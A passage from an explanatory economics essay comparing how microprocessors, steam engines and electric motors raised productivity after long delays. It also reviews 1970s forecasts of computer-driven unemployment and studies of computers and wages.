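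The adjustment is large, but it would not remove the slowdown. If the gap had built up evenly over the 46 years after 1971, correcting for it would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while growth in output per hour slowed by about 1.4 points. The adjustment could explain much more of the weak growth before 1995 only if most of the gap opened up in those years.

The estimate also depends on share prices. Intangible assets rarely have a price of their own, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred their value from what investors pay for firms. If a firm with an extra dollar of computers was worth an extra five dollars, they attributed the other four to intangible assets that came with the computers. But investors will also pay more for a firm that has used computers to shut out its competitors, which adds nothing to the country's productive assets. Well-managed firms may also buy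 more computers and be worth more for other reasons. And share prices change much faster than procedures and skills. American share prices fell by almost half between 2000 and 2002, but firms almost certainly did not lose half of their knowledge about using computers.

Averaging over many years smooths out the swings in share prices but does not solve the other two problems. A safer method is to add up what firms spend on training, design and reorganisation, although this requires a guess about how much of the spending creates anything lasting. Byrne and colleagues used this kind of measure of intangible investment when they corrected the figures for 1995 onwards, and it hardly changed the size of the slowdown in total factor productivity after 2004.

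### Making computers and using them

Productivity growth began to recover around 1995, but in January 2000 David wrote that even the optimists among academic economists were still waiting to see whether the recovery would last. Someone watching for the microprocessor's effects would therefore have needed several more years of data after they appeared to be confident that they were real.

Computers can raise an economy's productivity both in the firms that use them and in the factories that make them. Oliner and Sichel tried to separate the two effects. They found that growth in output per hour rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99, and divided the increase as follows.

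| Source of the increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More computers, software and communication equipment per hour worked | 0.46 |
| More efficient production of computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 |
| Higher total factor productivity growth in the rest of the economy | 0.32 |
| Other capital | 0.04 |
| Skills and experience of workers | −0.13 |
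| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 1.05 |

The use of information technology and the production of computers together account for 0.72 of a percentage point, or about two-thirds of the increase. Computer and chip makers had a large effect for such a small industry because their efficiency was rising quickly.

Oliner and Sichel inferred that efficiency from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while the cost of each worker and machine stays the same, manufacturers must be getting more chips from each, or they would go out of business. Intel's average profit margin rose from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, whereas it should have fallen if weak demand, particularly during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, had caused the drop in prices.

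The internet contributed little to the recovery at this stage. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion for online sales in 1999 and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the cost. The saving came to about $15 billion, or 0.2% of output in a $7 trillion economy, and it had built up over several years.

Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh reached a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. They estimated that computer hardware added 0.36 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–98, up from 0.17 in 1974–95. Oliner and Sichel's estimate for 1996–98 was 0.58. Most of the difference comes from definitions. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services people get from their own homes and durable goods as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total. They also assumed that a new computer becomes productive only after a year.

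Jorgenson's later estimates, reproduced by Reed College, show that annual growth in total factor productivity rose by about half a percentage point between 1990–95 and 1995–99. Half of that rise came from making information technology, whose contribution grew from 0.25 to 0.50 of a point a year. Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* describes an emerging consensus that both making and using the technology had contributed substantially to the revival.

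### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon did not share that consensus. In 1999 he argued that the whole improvement in the trend of productivity growth came from the manufacture of computers, and that the firms buying them had gained nothing that showed. Computer makers' output per hour was growing by 35.1% a year after 1995, compared with 25.1% before, and their share of business output had risen from 0.9% to 1.5%. Their contribution to national productivity growth had therefore increased by

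1.5% × 35.1% − 0.9% × 25.1% ≈ 0.3 of a percentage point

Gordon thought that much of the remaining improvement was temporary. Output per hour usually rises faster in a boom because firms get more work out of the staff they already have. After removing this effect and that of some changes in how statisticians measured prices, he found that the trend had improved by only 0.3 of a point. Computer makers accounted for all of that, so the trend in the rest of the economy had not improved.

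The result no longer held after the 1999 revision of the national accounts. With the new data, Gordon estimated that the trend had improved by about 0.5 of a percentage point, which left 0.2 for the rest of the economy. Oliner and Sichel also pointed out that it is hard to separate a trend from a boom before the boom ends.

The next few years were a better test. The boom ended in 2001 with a recession, yet output per hour grew faster in 2000–05 than in 1995–2000. Byrne and colleagues also found that information technology had substantially raised productivity in wholesale and retail trade, partly by letting firms reorganise. These industries buy computers rather than make them, and statisticians measure their output fairly well. So Gordon's claim that only the makers had gained was wrong, or at least was by 2004.

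He may have been partly right about demand. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a comment on Byrne and colleagues' paper, suggested that strong demand might account for 30% to 50% of the faster growth between 1995 and 2004. That estimate is not based on a calculation, and the recession of 2001 counts against the higher figure. The decade was unusual for both its strong demand and its computers, and with only one such decade to study, their effects are difficult to separate.

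Gordon's broader argument has held up better. He thinks growth was exceptional in 1920–70, when electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing were transforming daily life, and that nothing in particular went wrong in the 1970s. On this view, computers were never likely to bring back the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s for long.

### A boost that lasted about ten years

Output per hour in the business sector grew by about 3¼% a year from 1995 to 2004, but growth then slowed by more than 1¾ percentage points, according to Byrne and colleagues. If the faster pace had continued, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher. Total factor productivity growth also fell, from 1.4% a year in 2000–07 to 0.5% in 2007–19, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, though the crisis may have prolonged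 it.

Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls the early end of the boom disappointing. He thinks people who look to history for guidance about AI should give that early end as much weight as the slow start of electricity. The gain from computers was modest, even though the long wait for it might lead someone to expect a large one.

Byrne and colleagues suggest that firms had made the easiest improvements by the mid-2000s. They had reorganised the supply chain from factory to shop to hold less stock and employ fewer people, and had used computers to cut the cost of middle management. Such changes raise the level of productivity, but they raise its growth rate only while firms are making them. A retailer that halves its stock can't save the same money again the next year. Byrne and colleagues leave open the possibility that health care and education would see similar gains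 later.

The statistics suggest that productivity growth sped up about 24 years after the 4004 and stayed faster for about ten years. If output per hour had kept growing at its 1990–95 rate of 1.5% a year, it would have risen by 16% between 1995 and 2005. It actually rose by 31%. Americans were therefore producing about 13% more per hour in 2005 than they would have at the old rate, and computers were probably responsible for most, but not all, of that difference.

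## Jobs and daily life after the microprocessor: what was predicted and what happened

People were predicting what computers would do to jobs and daily life long before computers had any visible effect on productivity. Three British works from 1978 and 1979 made forecasts with dates and numbers, so we can check them. They predicted new products fairly well and unemployment badly. Computers did change people's work, starting well before productivity growth revived in 1995.

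### Five million unemployed

The BBC film *Now the Chips are Down* (Goldwyn, 1978) aired in March 1978, just over six years after the 4004 went on sale. It showed a machine reading a book to a blind man, a driverless tractor and a warehouse that needed no staff. In its programme listing, the BBC warned that chips were making offices, shops and factories more productive "in a way that will cost millions of jobs". The film also predicted the end of the typing pool, according to CosmoLearning's *Now The Chips Are Down*.

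Barrie Sherman, research director of a white-collar union, was a guest in the studio debate. The next year he and Clive Jenkins, the union's general secretary, published *The Collapse of Work*. Accounts of their forecast differ on the date. *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada* (Zeman, 1979) reports it as five million unemployed in Britain by 1990, but quotes a passage from the book that predicts about five million by the end of the century if Britain adopted the new technology, and up to 5.5 million if it did not. *Is a Machine After Your Job?*, a 1979 pamphlet by Harman, cites a press report that the union expected five million by the mid-1990s.

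The forecast was wrong for all three dates. The actual numbers below come from FRED's *Adjusted Unemployment in the United Kingdom*, and the 1990 rate comes from UK Housing Review's *Measures of employment and unemployment in the UK*. Zeman also reports the forecasts from the University of Warwick and from Iann Barron and Ray Curnow.

| Forecast for Britain | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10% unemployed by 1982 (Warwick) | Just over 10% |
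| 16% unemployed by 1990 (Barron and Curnow) | 7% |
| 5 million unemployed by 1990 | 2.05 million |
| 5 million unemployed by the mid-1990s | 2.44 million in 1995 |
| 5 million unemployed by the end of the century | 1.59 million in 2000 |

Every forecast for 1990 or later was at least double the actual figure. But in the mid-1980s the pessimists seemed right. Unemployment more than doubled between 1979 and 1984, to 3.24 million, and jobs were disappearing faster than Jenkins and Sherman had predicted.

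| Year | Change in jobs since 1978, as forecast | Change in number of employees since 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 (actual figure for 1984) | −5% | −9% |
| 1993 | −17% | −8% |
| 2003 | −23% | +5% |

A deep recession, high interest rates and a strong pound were the main causes of the early job losses. Most British factories used few chips or none in 1983, so chips can't have destroyed many of those jobs. A forecast can look accurate for years because something else causes the effect it predicted.

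Jenkins and Sherman also made forecasts for each industry. Their manufacturing forecasts add up to a fall from 7.2 million jobs in 1978 to 4.5 million in 2003. The actual number in 2003 was about 3.5 million, so they underestimated the loss of factory jobs, though foreign competition probably caused much of that loss. They were wrong about services, where they expected insurance, banking and finance to lose more than 40% of their jobs, and shops and wholesalers to lose 40%. The number of employees in the whole economy rose while manufacturing shrank by about half, so services must have added many jobs.

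Sources give two versions of a similar forecast by the academic Tom Stonier. Zeman reports that he predicted no more than 10% of the population would have a job in the usual sense within thirty years. Olewicz (2021), in *The Lost Hope of ‘The Mighty Micro’*, quotes him predicting on television that no more than 10% of workers would produce material goods, while the other 90% would work in services such as education and health care. Zeman's version was completely wrong, but the television version was close, since manufacturing, farming and mining employed roughly a tenth of British workers by 2009.

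### Why the job forecasts failed

The forecasters usually worked out how many people a machine could replace and assumed that the amount of work would stay the same. *The Collapse of Work* assumed that two or three people with word processors could do the work of ten typists. Seven or eight typists in ten would then lose their jobs, but only if offices typed no more than before. If cheaper typing led offices to produce four times as many pages, they would need about as many typists as before.

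There was already evidence that the amount of work would grow. French researchers had studied banking, insurance and accounting from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, expecting to find that computers had reduced employment. According to Zeman, they found that employment had grown about half as fast as the volume of services. Swedish officials had forecast a loss of office jobs, but the number of office workers kept rising.

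New kinds of work were even harder to estimate. Harman cites the BBC film's estimate of 60,000 software engineers for a fully computerised Britain. The country had several times that number by the early 2000s.

Some people predicted that employment would hold up. The British government's think tank argued that forecasts of three to five million unemployed made too little allowance for the new markets chips would create. Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979), the text of a Conservative pamphlet, argued that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that the real difficulty was moving people from one job to another. In the United States, a national commission whose members included Robert Solow had concluded in 1966 that automation was much like earlier technical change and that growing demand would provide enough jobs.

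The optimists were right about the total number of jobs, but the change badly hurt some workers. A typist who lost her job in 1985 at the age of 55 gained little when a company in another city hired a young programmer.

### Evans's predictions for the year 2000

Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist, expected a happier result in his 1979 book *The Mighty Micro*, which was followed by a television series. He allowed that the changes might come a decade or so late, according to a 2017 blog post also titled *The Mighty Micro*. The prediction about libraries comes from the Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)*.

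| Evans's prediction for about 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A whole library would fit in the space of one book | Correct: a disk drive could hold the text of tens of thousands of books |
| Computers would begin to replace schools and teachers | Four in five American schoolchildren used a computer at school in 2000, but they still had teachers |
| Coins and notes would almost disappear | Cash remained the most common way to pay in Britain until 2017 |
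| Print would be virtually obsolete | Wrong in 2000, much closer to the truth by 2017 |
| Artificial intelligence would advance dramatically | A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the broader advances came after 2010 |
| People would work 20 hours a week and retire at 50 | Wrong |

Evans also predicted robot lawnmowers, self-driving cars and a wristwatch that monitors the heart, all of which people can now buy or ride in. He did not foresee the internet, and thought people would communicate through the family television set. He was often right about which products would appear but expected them too soon, a fault that David called "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness.

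His prediction about leisure still has not come true. Granter (2008), in *A dream of ease*, reports that people in Britain and America were working longer hours by 2007 and would have to retire later. A machine that doubles what a worker can produce in an hour makes it possible to work half as long for the same income, but people may choose more income instead, or employers may not offer them the choice. Atkinson (2016), in *At the push of a button*, finds the same weakness in forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s, which predicted technical developments better than social ones.

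### Computers at work and at home

The chip did not spread through American homes at the pace Zeman described in 1979, seven to ten times faster than any earlier technology. The Census Bureau first asked about computers in its Current Population Survey in 1984, thirteen years after the 4004 went on sale, and found them in only 8% of households. According to the bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, 59% of adults who used a computer at home said they were still learning to use it.

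| Year | Workers using a computer at work | Homes with a computer | Homes with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 25% | 8% | – |
| 1989 | 37% | 15% | – |
| 1993 | 47% | 23% | – |
| 1997 | about 50% | 37% | 18% |
| 2000 | – | 51% | 42% |
| 2001 | – | 56% | 50% |

All these figures come from the same survey. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001) gives the home figures up to 2000, and Infoplease's *U.S. Households with Computers and Internet Use, 1984–2014* (2019) gives those for 2001. Economists studying computers and wages calculated the figures for work.

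Counting from 1971, computers took about 26 years to reach half of American workers and 29 years to reach half of homes. Home internet access took 30 years, and smartphones took about 42. Pew Research Center surveys found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 56% in 2013.

Smartphones took only about six years, counting from the first iPhone's release in 2007. The internet reached homes quickly because many already had a computer, which was the expensive part. In 1997 fewer than half of the households with a computer used the internet at home, and by 2000 more than four in five did. The internet also gave people a new reason to buy a computer.

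In 2000, 88% of families with incomes of $75,000 or more had a computer, compared with 28% of those with incomes below $25,000. Many people therefore first used a computer regularly at work, where the employer paid for it.

### Did computers raise wages?

Workers who used computers earned more than those who did not. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used the survey's figures for 1984 and 1989 to estimate how much more. He compared workers with similar education, experience and other characteristics, using an equation of this form:

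log of wage = *a* + *b* × (1 if the worker uses a computer, 0 if not) + effects of other characteristics

If *b* is 0.14, computer users earn about 15% more than otherwise similar workers. Krueger's estimates of the premium were mostly between 10% and 15%.

He thought computers could also explain a third to a half of the increase in the financial return to education during the 1980s. For example, if using a computer raises pay by 15%, and computer use grows by 20 percentage points more among graduates than among other workers, graduates' average pay rises by about 3% relative to everyone else's (15% × 20%).

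DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, doubted that the computers were responsible. In German surveys that asked workers about many different tools, computer users earned a premium much like the American one, but so did people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils at work. People who sat down to work also earned more. Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers are unlikely to pay extra for the skill. More likely, well-paid jobs involve desks, pencils and computers, and the people who get those jobs would earn more anyway.

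The pencil result undermines Krueger's estimate, but it doesn't show that computers had no effect on wages. A comparison of users with non-users can't detect an effect that both groups share. If computers made filing clerks less valuable and managers more valuable, wages would change even for clerks and managers who never used one.

### Routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane asked which parts of a job a computer can do. They called a task "routine" if a programmer could write explicit rules for it.

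| Type of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine mental work | Bookkeeping, filing | Replace workers |
| Routine manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers |
| Non-routine mental work | Diagnosing an illness, persuading a client | Make workers more productive |
| Non-routine manual work | Cleaning a building, driving a truck | Little effect |

As computing becomes cheaper, firms give more of their routine work to machines. The remaining tasks become more valuable, because someone still has to interpret the figures the machines produce. At one bank, machines that read images of cheques took over much of the work of clerks who had typed in the amounts. Employees who dealt with problem cheques got broader jobs, because managers reorganised the work so that one person could handle all the problems on an account.

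To test the idea nationally, they combined official ratings of the tasks in each occupation with employment figures from 1960 to 1998. Routine work had shrunk and non-routine mental work had grown, with the largest changes in the industries that computerised fastest. Their model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same. This result is less certain because it depends on comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of the job ratings.

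This account helps explain why the forecasts of 1978 went wrong. Harman quotes an unpublished report listing 29 occupations at risk, including secretaries, draughtsmen and postmen. But computers often took over part of a job, and the employer then changed the rest. A secretary who stops retyping letters, for example, can still arrange meetings and deal with visitors.

The line between routine and non-routine work depends on what programmers can do at the time. In 2003 driving seemed non-routine, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The account therefore describes the effects of computers that follow written rules and may be a poor guide to machines that learn from examples.

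### Before and after the productivity revival

Much of the change at work came before 1995. American manufacturers nearly quadrupled their use of robots between 1979 and 1981, according to *The future of work* (1982), though from a very low base. The share of routine work was falling by the 1980s, and the pay gap between graduates and other workers was widening. By 1993 almost half of American workers were using a computer.

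Computers could change jobs without raising productivity much. If a bank replaces its clerks with a machine that costs almost as much as their wages, its total costs hardly fall, but the clerks still lose their jobs. National figures also combine the firms that gained from computers with those that wasted money on them, so some of the effects cancel out. Computers were changing clerical work more than a decade before the productivity statistics showed their effect.

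Most of the change at home came after 1995. Computers reached half of American households in 2000 and the internet did in 2001, both during the revival. Smartphones reached half of adults only around 2013, years after the revival ended.

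## Steam and electric power: two earlier delays

The 24 years between the first microprocessor and the revival of US productivity growth are short compared with the delays for steam and electric power. Steam engines added little to British productivity until about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Electric power had its main effect on American factories in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Steam was slow mainly because early engines cost so much to run. Economists still disagree about why electricity was slow. Some think factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors, and others think most factories could not get cheap power.

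### Steam engines in Britain

Thomas Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of mines, first ran in 1712. It burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine, patented in 1769, burned 12.5 pounds.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker, using the same kind of growth accounting that Oliner and Sichel applied to computers. The table gives his results in percentage points a year.

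| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker was too small to notice before 1830. It peaked between 1850 and 1870, 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. Even then, steam accounted for perhaps a third of the growth, which was a little over 1% a year in the middle of the century.

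Each figure combines the effect of having more steam equipment with the effect of the equipment getting cheaper to use. To estimate the second effect for factory engines, Crafts worked out what the country saved. A horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in the prices of 1900. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so the saving was

£3.9 × 9.66 million ≈ £37.7 million

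or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05% a year.

Steam contributed so little at first because few people used it. In 1800 Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam engines and 120,000 of water wheels. Steam matched water only in 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. In the United States, water remained the cheaper source of power in most places until the 1850s.

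Mill owners who kept their water wheels were probably right to do so. In a Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in 1800, including interest and depreciation, and still cost about £20 in 1830. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Most of the later savings came from running engines at higher pressure, which gets more work out of the same coal. Engineers in Cornwall were already doing this in the early nineteenth century, because the local tin mines paid a lot for coal. Lancashire had cheap coal, and its mills needed steadier power than the Cornish engines gave. High pressure became worthwhile there only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Engineers worked on it much more after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it worked. By then engines used about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and by the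 early twentieth century they used 2 pounds.

Fuel efficiency was important for steamships because they had to carry their own coal, which took up cargo space, and longer voyages needed more of it. A ship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships of that period burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and few routes were profitable. In 1870 the longest economic voyage was still about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamships could trade profitably between Britain and the Far East, helped by cheap steel that made their hulls lighter.

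Railways were much quicker. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, the main routes were in place by the early 1850s, and railways' contribution to growth peaked 20 to 40 years after that line opened.

Crafts also compared steam with computers. Computers, software and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, during the Solow paradox. That is more than steam added to British growth at its peak. The comparison favors computers, because American statisticians adjust for improvements in their quality more thoroughly than anyone can for steam engines. Crafts's rough correction for this would lower the computer figure by almost 0.2 points, leaving it only slightly above steam's. He suggested that the true paradox might be how much people had expected of computers.

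The estimates leave out spillovers, such as improvements in other machines that steam made possible. Crafts thought these were negligible before 1850, since inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Spillovers may have been larger after that, when better engines made it easier to concentrate industry in big towns. Including them would therefore increase the estimate of steam's main effect but wouldn't move it to an earlier date.

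### A factory run by shafts and belts

Replacing a water wheel with a steam engine did not require a new kind of factory. In both cases, a single source of power turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used reports by engineers and factory managers to piece together how this system worked and how electric motors replaced it.

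The shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft stopped every machine in the room, and a broken engine stopped the whole factory. Workers had to tighten the belts and fill thousands of small oilers. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work had to travel back and forth across the building. Factories often had several storeys to keep the machines close to the engine. The belts passed between floors through holes, which also let fires spread.

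### Three ways to use an electric motor

American manufacturers began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Edison started selling electricity. At first they mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, installed its motors in the basement, near the steam engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained because wires brought in cheap power from a dam upriver. A large factory with no dam nearby was usually better off keeping its steam engine. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, likewise found that electric drive could hardly compete with established steam power on the cost of energy, so its promoters had to look for things steam could not easily do.

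In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, which turned an average of about 120 feet of shafting each. A department could start or stop without the rest of the factory. It could also face in any direction. In 1897 a company in Connecticut built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive with belts.

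Factories that switched to group drive typically used 20% to 25% less coal. That sounds impressive, but fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even the largest of these savings would have reduced total costs by less than 1%:

25% × 3% = 0.75%

The third arrangement, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It made a much larger difference, because companies no longer had to design the factory around its source of power. Managers could place machines in the order of the work. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so companies could put up lighter buildings, often of one storey. Cranes could move freely overhead. A fault in one motor stopped only one machine, and a company could extend its factory without halting production to rehang the shafts. Workers could control the speed of their machines more precisely, and had better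 light and not as much greasy dust. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker was an enthusiast, and companies with disappointing results were probably less keen to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But it would still have been many times larger than the saving in coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

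### Why most factories waited until the 1920s

Engineers therefore knew the main advantages of unit drive by 1901, but it did not become the most common arrangement until after the First World War. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this history to argue that the slow effect of computers was not unusual. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors took about two more decades to provide half of factory power. Devine's figures show the full increase.

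| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

These figures include motors that merely turned old shafts. Nobody collected statistics on how many factories had a motor for each machine, so Devine inferred the timing from textbooks, debates among engineers and the kinds of machines on sale.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, blame the slow pace largely on old factories that still worked. An invented example shows why a sensible owner might keep one. A factory with shafts costs $90,000 a year to run, and one with unit drive costs $75,000 for the same output. Either would cost $200,000 to build, or $20,000 a year in interest and depreciation. The old factory has no resale value, so an owner who replaced it with unit drive would save $15,000 a year in running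 costs but take on $20,000 a year in interest and depreciation.

| | Old factory with shafts | New factory with shafts | New factory with unit drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs per year | $90,000 | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost of building per year | already spent | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total still to pay per year | $90,000 | $110,000 | $95,000 |

A company building its first factory would save $15,000 a year by choosing unit drive, but for the owner of the old factory, replacing it would cost an extra $5,000 a year. Unit drive would therefore spread only as old factories wore out or new ones opened. Many owners added motors to old buildings, but they gained less because they kept much of the old layout. In the 1920s, conditions for investment were good and companies built many new factories.

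Motors for unit drive were also expensive. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor only had to handle their average load plus a margin. With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, which had to be strong enough for that machine's hardest work. Together, these motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor.

The machines had to change too. In 1901 manufacturers still generally built machine tools to run from a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for individual motors, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors only as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. They became more useful as factories bought specialised machines that did one job at a fairly constant speed.

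Finally, factories needed a supply of electricity. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. In 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from electric utilities, whose large steam turbines made electricity more cheaply. The real price of electricity fell substantially after 1914–17. Small companies that could not afford a generator could now run motors, and some utilities helped them start. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free.

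### The productivity surge of the 1920s

According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade it rose by 76%, compared with 22% for the whole private economy. Output per hour in manufacturing also rose quickly, and the capital needed for each unit of output fell after rising for decades. These changes are what one would expect if companies were removing shafts, putting up lighter buildings and keeping their machines busy for more of the day.

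The improvement was also widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. The economist Arnold Harberger compared productivity growth that happens everywhere at once to yeast, and growth that shoots up in scattered industries for unrelated reasons to mushrooms. David and Wright thought the 1920s looked like yeast because so many industries sped up together. A cause that affects so many industries at the same time could well be a general-purpose technology.

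David also compared industries with one another, using their secondary motors. These are motors that run on electricity generated inside the factory, and he treated their spread as a sign that companies were fitting motors to individual machines. The calculation was essentially

increase in productivity growth = *a* + *b* × growth of horsepower in secondary motors

A positive *b* means that the industries adding such motors fastest also had the largest improvements in productivity growth. David and Wright found a strong link between the two and attributed it to spillovers. But an industry that was doing well for other reasons would probably also have built new factories, and by the 1920s most new factories had electric motors. The link therefore supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of the growth the motors caused.

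David and Wright gave electricity only part of the credit. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year migrated to the United States. The war and then new laws ended this, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and kept their workers for longer. Companies were also learning to manage production better. In the early 1920s Henry Ford cut the time between mining iron ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4, mainly by controlling the flow of materials (Devine, 1982, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*).

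### How much of the growth came from electricity?

In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer tried to measure how much electricity contributed to productivity growth. They repeated David's comparison between industries with new productivity estimates that allowed for improvements in workers' education, and added the productivity gains in making electrical machinery. Electrical equipment accounted for only 28% of total factor productivity growth in manufacturing in the 1920s, even with spillovers included. Its contribution also varied more from industry to industry than that of everything else. They concluded that the growth had many separate causes, although it was so widespread that it looked as if it had a common one.

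This is a serious objection to treating the whole surge as the delayed effect of electric power, but it still leaves electricity with a large effect. If total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by about 5% a year, 28% of that is 1.4 percentage points. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, so electric power in factories would have added roughly 0.35 of a percentage point a year to national growth. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because allowing for better-educated workers reduces the 5%.

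In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas challenged electricity's status more directly. They studied patents that belonged to publicly traded companies in the 1920s and concluded that electrical inventions did not have the traits of a general-purpose technology. Petralia (2018) points out that such a result could mean either that the technology does not fit the definition or that the patents measure it poorly. The 1920s sample also comes late, forty years after the first power stations.

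Two replies used different evidence. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) examined electrical and electronic patents from 1860 to 1930 and found that electricity did meet the criteria for a general-purpose technology (GPT). *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argued that patents cannot reveal effects on productivity and examined Swedish industry instead. There, electrification clearly raised output per unit of energy, at least in industries that used electricity for several purposes. This is a narrower result than a rise in total factor productivity, because energy was a small part of most companies' costs. When factories gained from electricity matters more for the length of the delay than whether electricity counts as a general-purpose technology.

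Other countries electrified later than the United States, which allows a further test. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, found that British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker in 1925 as American ones had in 1912. If electricity caused the American surge, productivity growth in the other countries should have risen 10 to 15 years later than in the United States.

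| Country | Earlier growth in manufacturing output per worker, per year | Later growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.3% (1870–1913) | 2.5% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 0.9% (1896–1927) | 3.1% (1927–38) |
| Germany | 2.7% (1902–13) | 2.8% (1925–38) |

Britain and Japan fit the prediction but Germany does not, although a lost war, hyperinflation and a depression might have hidden any benefit there. Ristuccia and Solomou concluded at the time that electricity could explain the faster growth. They also dated the American improvement differently from David and Wright. After separating the long-term trend from booms and slumps, they found that American growth began to speed up around 1906, only 24 years after Edison's first power station in New York.

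Ristuccia and Solomou later became more sceptical. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), they compiled new figures that included France and found no general boost to productivity from electric power. The gains varied widely between countries and industries. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a general-purpose technology reliably produces a surge after a delay. They fit better with the idea that the gains depend on local conditions, such as the price of power and the state of the economy.

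### Fast gains where power was cheap

National figures combine factories that had cheap electricity with factories that did not. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) separates them, using figures for American industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. It identifies which counties had a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres. Electricity was cheaper there, and early power lines could not carry it far at a reasonable cost. The paper also records how much power each industry used in 1890, before electric motors were common, because the heaviest users had the most to gain from cheap electricity.

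For each year they estimated an equation of this form:

growth in output per worker since 1890 = *γ* × (industry's power use in 1890) × (1 if near a hydroelectric plant, 0 if not) + industry effect + county effect

The industry effect removes anything that helped an industry everywhere, such as a new kind of machine, and the county effect removes anything that helped all the industries in one place, such as a good harbour. *γ* then shows whether industries that used a lot of power did especially well near cheap electricity.

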